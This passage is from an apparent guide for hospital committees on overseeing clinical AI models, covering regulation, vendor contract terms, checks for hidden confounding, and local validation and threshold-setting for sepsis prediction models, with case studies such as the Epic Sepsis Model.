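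The FDA's rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. These reporting duties start when somebody suspects the device, and few people will suspect a sepsis model of harming a patient it never flagged. The FDA can order a follow-up study of some devices, but it does not generally require manufacturers to measure a cleared device's accuracy at every hospital.

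Manufacturers of AI devices can ask the FDA to authorise future updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. This lets manufacturers repair a drifting model quickly, but it also means a model can change legally without a new public clearance that would alert the hospital.

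The FDA now has fewer specialists to examine these devices. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units left or lost their jobs after cuts began in early 2025. A government spokesperson replied the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to document training data and accuracy, build in logging and monitor performance after sale. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so hospitals cannot yet rely on them. The EU's older medical device law already requires manufacturers to follow up their products after sale.

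### Vendors' reasons for secrecy

A vendor may have some sound reasons for withholding information, since a competitor could copy a model from its weights and exact formulas. But a committee can monitor a model without those. It needs the list of inputs, the definition of the outcome and the version history, and it can sign a confidentiality agreement to get them.

Training records belong to other hospitals' patients, and the vendor may have no right to share them. The committee could learn what it needs from summary figures, such as the share of patients over 85 or on dialysis, which wouldn't identify anyone. Results from other sites can mislead if given alone, because customers use different thresholds and definitions. The vendor can state the threshold and definition beside each result and leave out the hospital's name.

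Documentation also costs money. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion. But hospitals are unlikely to see lower prices, because ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will spend the savings on innovation, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Some of the cost will shift to hospitals if each has to find out for itself what the vendor could have documented once.

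Low use by clinicians is poor evidence that the attributes are useless. The analyst who sets up the monitoring needs them, and a hospital may have one such analyst among hundreds of clinical users. ONC's point is fair for the clinical users themselves, since a nurse answering an alert has no time to read about training data.

The harder disagreement is over whether the market will get vendors to supply the documentation that the rule no longer requires. ONC expects more competition and more choice for hospitals. A large health system may be able to insist on full documentation, but a small hospital that runs its whole record on one vendor's software cannot easily switch vendors over a missing list of model inputs.

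More disclosure alone would not have been enough. Epic reported AUROC figures in its model briefs, but researchers who tested three of the models elsewhere found lower figures. A hospital with limited bargaining power should prioritize getting the means to run its own tests over getting a longer description from the vendor.

### Terms to put in the contract

The contract should require written notice at least 30 days before any change to the model, its inputs or its default threshold. The notice should include the new version number, the reason for the change and before-and-after test results. Urgent repairs can go out at once, with notice the same day. During the 30 days, the example hospital can run both versions on about 1,000 patients and look for scores that differ. It will see only about 40 sepsis cases in that time, too few to prove a modest loss of sensitivity, so it should have the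 right to postpone an update that looks doubtful. When one customer confirms a fault, the vendor should also have to tell every customer within a few days.

The hospital needs its own log of every score, with the time, the model version, the input values and a flag on any missing value the model filled in. The log should also record whether an alert appeared. With the scores alone, an analyst could see that a patient scored 8% but not that the model had substituted a normal white-cell count for a missing one. The hospital must be able to keep the log for longer than the label lag, the time it takes to learn the true outcome, which means more than three years for breast screening and more than ten for a heart-risk score. It also needs access after the contract ends, in case it has to trace affected patients.

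The hospital should be free to test the model on its own patients, with or without outside researchers, and to publish the results, good or bad. The vendor can have 30 days to correct errors and point out trade secrets, but should not be able to block publication. If a contract forbids publication, the next buyer has only the vendor's figures. Patel and colleagues could compare Epic's figures with other hospitals' results only because researchers had published those results.

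Finally, the hospital must be able to switch the model off at any time, on one ward or all of them, without the vendor's consent and without a penalty. Its own staff need a control that works at night and at weekends. In the white-cell example, two weeks passed between the committee's vote and the day the alerts stopped. At ten extra missed patients a month, that delay meant about five people got no warning. Payments should stop while the model is off because of a suspected fault.

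A hospital can do without a few of these terms if the vendor refuses them. It can detect many unannounced updates by scoring a fixed set of old records every week and checking whether the results change. It can also accept a delay before it publishes. But it needs logged scores to measure the model's accuracy, and its own control over the model to act promptly on what it finds. If the vendor refuses either, the committee should not let the model run.

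## Checking the model for hidden confounding

Once a hospital has the list of a model's inputs and a log of its scores, it can look for hidden confounding, which machine-learning researchers also call shortcut learning. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal it, because developers usually test on a randomly held-out part of their own records. Any misleading pattern in the training data is then in the test data too, and a model that relies on the pattern gets a better result.

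Suppose antibiotic use at the invented hospital matches the earlier example: 60% of sepsis patients and 10% of the others. A model that ignores vital signs and flags anyone on antibiotics would flag 120 of the 1,000 patients each month: 24 of the 40 with sepsis and 96 of the other 960. Its sensitivity would be 60% and its AUROC 0.75, which a committee could easily mistake for a useful result. But the 24 sepsis patients it flags are already being treated, and it gives no warning for the other 16.

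Four studies from 2015 to 2024 each describe a different way hidden confounding can arise. Some of the models are old, but the confounding comes from how hospitals treat patients and keep records, so it can affect newer models too.

### Treatment that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

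Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk in pneumonia. When the team asked them about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients whom intensive care was keeping alive.

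The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct them for asthma but could not inspect them to find out what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. So the team chose logistic regression for use on patients.

Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed data on 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a newer kind of model that adds up a readable curve for each input. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause for these last two patterns, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed.

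Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used to decide. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls this model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

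### The hospital as a clue to the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network of Indiana hospitals. The team trained a neural network on the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

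Even the 0.931 owed much to mixing two very different hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. In about 73 of every 100 random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets those 73 pairs right, and tossing a coin when both patients come from the same hospital brings the total to about 86. The researchers tested this rule, which used no images, and its AUROC was 0.861.

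A neural network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but covering the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

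The team also ran an experiment to see whether pneumonia models use this information. It built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC was 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The second model would have looked much better in an ordinary test on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so chance could partly explain the drop there from 0.732 to 0.641, but it cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

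### A label that measures something else

Large US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The score was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its outcome label was the cost of their care in the following year, which is easy to get from insurance claims.

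The score was a well-calibrated predictor of cost for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5%, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score where patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust in the health system. Because the score predicted cost, it underestimated the needs of patients who got less care.

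Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that closing the gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but their judgement did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

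The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs. The number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Strictly speaking, the fault was in the label rather than in an input, but a committee faces the same difficulty in detecting either, because the model performs well when tested against the label.

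### Inputs that contain the doctor's suspicion

A sepsis model is useful if it warns staff before they suspect sepsis themselves. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the Epic Sepsis Model did this at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it updated its score every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 patients, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. The table combines AUROCs from the paper and from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

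| Predictions that count | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' existing judgment about the patient. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once a patient shows symptoms, so a model that uses these orders as inputs picks up what the doctor already thinks.

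This probably does not account for the whole fall, because patients look healthier many hours before they become septic and are harder for any model to identify then. But for a committee that wants an early warning, the cause matters less than the fact that the score ranked patients no better than chance before staff at this hospital had acted.

### Six checks and what they would have caught

A committee can go through six checks in order. The first two need little more than a meeting and some patient charts. The table gives a hindsight judgement of whether each check would have exposed the problem in the four cases.

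| Check | Asthma and pneumonia | Chest X-rays | Cost as the label | Sepsis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the causal diagram | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Audit the label | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cut the data at clinical suspicion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Test across sites and devices | Probably not | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Remove suspect inputs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
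| Compare subgroups | No | Yes | Yes, if by illness | Partly |

The committee draws a causal diagram, which shows each factor as a point, with arrows from causes to effects. For the invented hospital's model, arrows would run from infection to fever, from fever to the doctor's suspicion, and from suspicion to antibiotics. The committee then marks every input (here, antibiotics) that comes after a clinician's decision, and any treatment that lies between an input and the outcome. In the pneumonia study, a lung specialist could have drawn the path from asthma through intensive care to survival in a few minutes.

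The diagram contains only the causes that the people drawing it think of. A radiologist might have added the hospital to the chest X-ray diagram, but probably not the way it stored its images. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to learn that Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, and that the department's files had black and white reversed.

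To audit the label, the committee should first compare the vendor's definition of the outcome with the decision the score is meant to support. In the care-management case, the definition alone would have revealed the mismatch between cost and illness. Clinicians should then read a sample of charts and ask whether the label is correct, means the same thing for all patients and comes early enough. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as pneumonia even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other two sources used.

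*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis that many models use as their label. A model that predicts this label three hours ahead would therefore flag the patient four hours after clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

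Data can be confounded even when the labels are correct. The pneumonia data accurately recorded which patients died, but those outcomes came after treatment, and the hospital needed to know the risk without treatment.

For each patient, an analyst finds the first sign of clinical suspicion, which is the earliest order for a blood culture or antibiotics, and discards all later predictions. Suppose the invented hospital's model flags 24 of the 40 sepsis patients in a month, but 15 of those alerts came after such an order. Only nine patients got an early warning, so the relevant sensitivity is 22.5%, not 60%. The analyst should also set a comparable cut-off for patients without sepsis, because a patient whose whole stay counts has more chances to get a high score than one whose record stops on the second day.

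Developers can also build a time cutoff into the model. Belfer summarises a recent study of more than 2.3 million children's emergency visits, in which the models used only the first four hours of data to predict sepsis within 48 hours, before any organ had begun to fail. Their AUROC was at least 0.9. The cutoff avoids much of the problem, but the inputs included the triage category, which is a nurse's judgement of how urgent the case is.

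The cut relies on recorded orders, but staff often worry about a patient before their orders show it. A nurse may take the patient's temperature more often, or a doctor may request one more routine test. In the pneumonia data, the model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. A model can therefore learn from a doctor's judgment just by using whether a test result exists.

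**Testing across sites and devices** is the right check for the chest X-ray model, whose AUROC fell on images from Indiana. The committee should also compare wards and machines within its own hospital. At Mount Sinai, a neural network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on the test images. Pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for use in a single hospital could learn to base its pneumonia score on which scanner took the image.

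This test won't catch a shortcut that works in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors treat by putting a tube into the chest. A model might learn to recognise the tube and do well wherever doctors use one, yet miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. The asthma pattern would probably also have held in other hospitals that sent patients with asthma to intensive care, and the cost problem reappeared in the manufacturer's national data.

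To test a suspect input, the developer can retrain the model without it. A hospital that cannot do this can run a test copy on old records, with that input set to the same value for every patient. For the "model" that flags patients on antibiotics, the AUROC would drop from 0.75 to 0.50. A drop like this shows that the model depends on the input, but the committee still has to decide whether that dependence is sound, because removing a useful measurement also lowers accuracy.

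Leaving an input out of a model may not remove its influence, because other inputs can carry the same information. The care-management score, for example, did not use race. In the pneumonia data, wheezing was a separate input, so a model retrained without asthma might shift some of asthma's weight to wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing one input can change the curves of the others. Deleting asthma also makes the model treat it as harmless, when the true risk without hospital care is much higher. Caruana and colleagues therefore suggest that experts could instead set the asthma term to raise the predicted risk.

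An image has no single column that a developer can delete to remove a confounder. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a way to train a model whose predictions do not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or from the back. A model could use the beam's direction as a shortcut because patients who are too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from the front. The resulting model did better than a standard model on images from another hospital. But the method removes only a factor that the developer has already thought of and recorded.

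The analyst **compares subgroups**, such as wards, scanners, age groups and ethnic groups, by calculating accuracy and calibration separately for each. At least one comparison should use a measure other than the model's own label. When Obermeyer and colleagues tested the care-management score, it passed on cost, which was its label, but failed on illness. In the chest X-ray study, a committee that saw the separate results of 0.805 and 0.733 would have had reason to distrust the combined 0.931. For a sepsis model, splitting patients by whether they had already received antibiotics approximates the cut at clinical suspicion.

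This calibration check would have missed the asthma problem. The model predicted few deaths among people with asthma, and few of them died, so its calibration for the group could look excellent. Collecting enough cases in a small group can also take years.

### Why no check on records can prove that confounding is absent

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 pneumonia patients with asthma. All of them went to intensive care and five died. Perhaps asthma is harmless and five would also have died at home. Or perhaps 30 would have died at home and intensive care saved 25 of them. The records would be the same in both cases, so any calculation on them would give the same answer. More records of the same kind would not help, because none would show what happens to such patients at home.

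Kusner and Loftus explain in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many different sets of causes can produce the same data. A modeller therefore generally cannot find the right causal diagram from the data alone, and also needs experiments and expert knowledge. But an experiment that sent some asthma patients home at random would be unethical. A hospital could instead study patients who missed intensive care because the unit was full, but it would have to assume that they were otherwise similar to those admitted and that the rest of their care was normal.

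The six checks are still worth doing, because any of them can expose a fault that would make the model unfit for use. If they find nothing, the committee can ask how large an undetected problem would have to be to change its decision. Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for unmeasured factors.

In the invented hospital, nine of 40 sepsis patients got an alert before the first recorded order. Suppose nurses were already worried about three of the nine but had not written it down. The alert would then have been early for only six patients, or 15%. If the committee would accept 15%, it can proceed despite the uncertainty. If it requires 20%, it has to find out what the nurses knew, for instance by asking them on each shift which patients they are worried about, before they see any scores.

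## Validating the model locally before it affects care

A model that passes the checks for hidden confounding still needs a test on the hospital's own patients. External validation tests a model on patients from a different place or period than the developer's, so it only shows that the model worked somewhere else. The hospital can do most of its local testing before any clinician sees a score. The committee fixes the outcome definition and the pass marks, tests the model on past records, runs it silently on live data, chooses an alert threshold, checks subgroups and then decides whether to use the model.

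Many US hospitals did not do this with the Epic Sepsis Model, and its history shows what local testing can reveal.

### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2018 to 2026

Epic released the model in 2018. Epic built the first version, a regression formula, on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's documents listed its AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using the model by 2021.

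In June 2021, a University of Michigan team published what it called the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and reported an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The model missed 1,709 sepsis patients, 60% of whom received timely antibiotics anyway. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated in time.

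Epic disputed the findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before putting the model into use. It added that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

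The objection to the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more sepsis patients than the two-thirds it already missed. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is fair, and it is a good reason for every hospital to test the model before using it.

Epic and the Michigan team also used different definitions of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and dated onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's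 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team's figure of 0.63 is more useful to a hospital that wants a warning before its staff act.

Later studies of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model were also discouraging. One found that it relied on clinicians' own suspicions. Another, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

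Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new model, version 2, combines many decision trees and uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can refit it to local patients.

The largest test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026), which followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. Version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate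 test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

All four systems had refitted version 2 first, so their results don't show how well it works as the vendor supplies it. They also collected the data after the alerts had gone live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. The alerts may therefore have made the model look more accurate than it was. The share of patients with sepsis did not change at any site after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

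In August 2025, three years after the release of version 2, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. None of these comparisons favours version 1, but switching takes work because the hospital has to refit the new model, choose a new threshold and test both.

### Fix the outcome definition and the pass marks

The committee should choose its definition of the outcome before anyone sees a result, because otherwise it could pick whichever definition gives the result it likes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, and checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare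 uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

The definition should also exclude anything the staff already know. At Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, a team planned to predict which heart patients would die or have a transplant. They realised that every transplant patient had already been on a waiting list, so doctors would learn nothing new from a correct prediction of a transplant. Yan and colleagues report that the team changed the outcome to death or joining the list.

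A pass mark has to specify what counts as one prediction, because a sepsis model may score the same patient hundreds of times. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 without refitting at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest score, using only the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis. It averaged 0.62 when they checked every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The first method gave 6 false alerts for each true one, and the second gave 24.

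The first method makes the model look better than it is, partly because most patients without sepsis leave quickly. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to reach a high score. A hospital that plans one review per patient can use the per-stay figures. If nurses will get repeated alerts, the committee should use the hourly figures, which are closer to what the nurses will experience.

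The invented hospital might set these pass marks, counting one alert per stay:

- Sensitivity is at least 50%.
- PPV is at least 20%, because the rapid response team can see five patients to find one case.
- At least 15% of sepsis patients get an alert before the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics.

### Test the model on past records

An analyst can run the model on a year of old records in a few weeks. At the invented hospital, a year of records includes 480 sepsis cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about four percentage points. If the model clearly fails, the committee can reject it without a silent trial.

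A refitted model needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used to refit it, preferably patients from a later period. Mass General Brigham refitted version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. The team also read 35 randomly chosen charts to check that its database queries identified sepsis correctly.

Testing a model on old records can give it information that it would not have had at the time. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at ten and enters it at noon, the record may show ten o'clock. A test that uses this time gives the model the reading two hours early, so Yan and colleagues recommend using the time of entry.

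### Run the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients, but clinicians do not see the scores. Because the model uses the real data feeds, the trial can expose a missing laboratory code or a slow connection that a test on tidied records would miss. It also shows whether the model still performs as it did on last year's patients.

The length of a silent trial depends on how quickly cases occur and how long their labels take to arrive:

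length = cases needed ÷ cases per month + label lag

The table applies this to a sepsis model with a true sensitivity of 60% and labels that arrive half a month late. The smaller hospital is a fifth the size of the invented one and has eight cases a month.

| What the hospital wants to know | Sepsis cases needed | Invented hospital (months) | Smaller hospital (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 15 points | 41 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
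| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 92 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Whether sensitivity exceeds 50%, with an 80% chance of showing it | 194 | 5.4 | 25 |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 369 | 9.7 | 47 |

The third row matters if the committee wants firm evidence that the model meets its pass mark. With 92 cases, a model that truly catches 60% has only about an even chance of getting a 95% interval entirely above 50%, which means many sound models would fail.

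About 100 cases are also enough for a rough check of calibration. If the predicted risks of 2,500 patients add up to 100 cases, chance alone will usually put the observed number between about 80 and 120. A count of 150 would mean the predicted risks are too low. Checking calibration separately for low-risk and high-risk patients takes more cases. The team at Mass General Brigham used a published method by Riley and colleagues to calculate the minimum sample for its trial.

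If 2% of patients had sepsis instead of 4%, the hypothetical hospital would need 4.6 months to accumulate 92 cases, and the trial would last just over five months. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, waiting for outcomes adds a month.

When outcomes take years to appear, as in breast screening, a hospital has to test the model's accuracy on old records. Running the model for a month without using its scores in care can still show whether images reach it and whether its scores resemble those from past patients.

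At the invented hospital, three months is a reasonable length for the silent sepsis trial. The past records already give a precise estimate of the model's performance, so the trial only needs to show whether live performance is much worse. If sensitivity was 60% in the past records and is 40% on 92 live cases, the analyst should look for a broken input before concluding that the model is at fault.

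### Choose a local threshold

A threshold that suits one hospital can be wrong for another, even with the same software. In the four-system study, the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. The scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 35 does not mean a 35% risk of sepsis.

At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters in the analysis had sepsis, or 41 in every 1,000. With a sensitivity of 60%, the model flags 25 of them and misses 16. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, was 83%, so it also flags 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163 false alerts. At MetroHealth, 18 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, so the model flags 11 and misses 7. The specificity was 96%, which gives about 39 false alerts among the other 982.

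| Per 1,000 encounters | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Sepsis patients flagged | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| False alerts | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Published PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The published PPVs differ slightly from those the counts would give, because the specificities are rounded.

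If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, nurses would spend about 31 hours on alerts per 1,000 encounters at Michigan and about 8 at MetroHealth. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, which usually lowers positive predictive value, but MetroHealth's was higher than Michigan's because the model flagged a much smaller share of patients without sepsis. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of the flagged patients at MetroHealth would have had sepsis.

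Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts before the patient reaches hospital. At Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth. Michigan is also a referral centre with sicker patients, whose sepsis is harder to distinguish from their other illnesses.

The 60% sensitivity does not account for every patient with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Michigan had 59 cases per 1,000 encounters before the exclusion, so the 25 flagged patients are about 42% of the total. The same calculation gives about 48% at MetroHealth. Staff may already have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients, but the committee should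 know that the model cannot warn about them.

Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for first tests of version 2 of its sepsis model. At the Boston hospitals, that threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases. At Michigan it would have caught fewer than 60%, and at MetroHealth it would have produced more alerts than were needed to catch 60%. The default is a reasonable place to start a silent trial, but each hospital needs to set its own threshold before the model goes live.

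The threshold also depends on what staff will do after an alert. Yan and colleagues give a made-up example of a model that predicts death. If the threshold is set so that half the alerts are right, the model sends about seven a month and catches 19% of the patients who die. At a lower threshold, it sends about 49 a month and catches 75%. If each alert leads to a consultation with one of a few palliative-care specialists, those specialists may only be able to manage seven a month. A ward team that screens the alerts first could handle more.

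The analyst should choose the threshold using past records and then test it on patients in the silent trial. A threshold chosen and tested on the same patients looks better than it is.

### Check subgroups

At the Boston hospitals, the threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69, but it also flagged about a third of the patients in that age group who didn't have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases. That younger group had 54 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from 22% to 48%, but even 48% is well below the overall 62%. The model performed similarly across racial groups.

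The committee should also separate patients by where they receive care. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and the model usually classified them correctly, which raised the overall AUROC to 0.89. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the alert on its wards should set its pass marks for ward patients, because a good result in the emergency department could hide a poor one on the wards.

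If the model fails validation in a subgroup, the hospital can set a different threshold for that subgroup or leave it out of the first rollout. Lowering the threshold for younger patients would catch more of their sepsis but also cause more false alerts. The committee should treat the new threshold as provisional because it is based on so few cases.

### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial hides the scores from clinicians, so it cannot show how they will respond. Nurses may ignore the alerts, doctors may give antibiotics to people who don't need them, and staff may worry less about a patient because the model has not flagged her. If the invented hospital's model flags 24 of 40 sepsis patients but nurses act on only half of those alerts, at most 12 patients can benefit, and some of them would have been treated promptly anyway.

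Good accuracy is weak evidence that fewer patients will die. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert went live. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. That would lower the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

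A silent trial can at least test the rules for sending alerts, provided the hospital logs every score. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis triggered the mute, which then blocked alerts closer to onset. A committee that tests the scores without the mute would miss this problem.

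### Decide, then validate again

After the silent trial, the committee compares the results with its pass marks and approves the model, sends it back for repair or rejects it. It should not lower a pass mark because the model narrowly missed it. If the mark was unreasonable, for example because the response team turns out to have time for more alerts, the committee can change it but should record the reason before looking at any more results.

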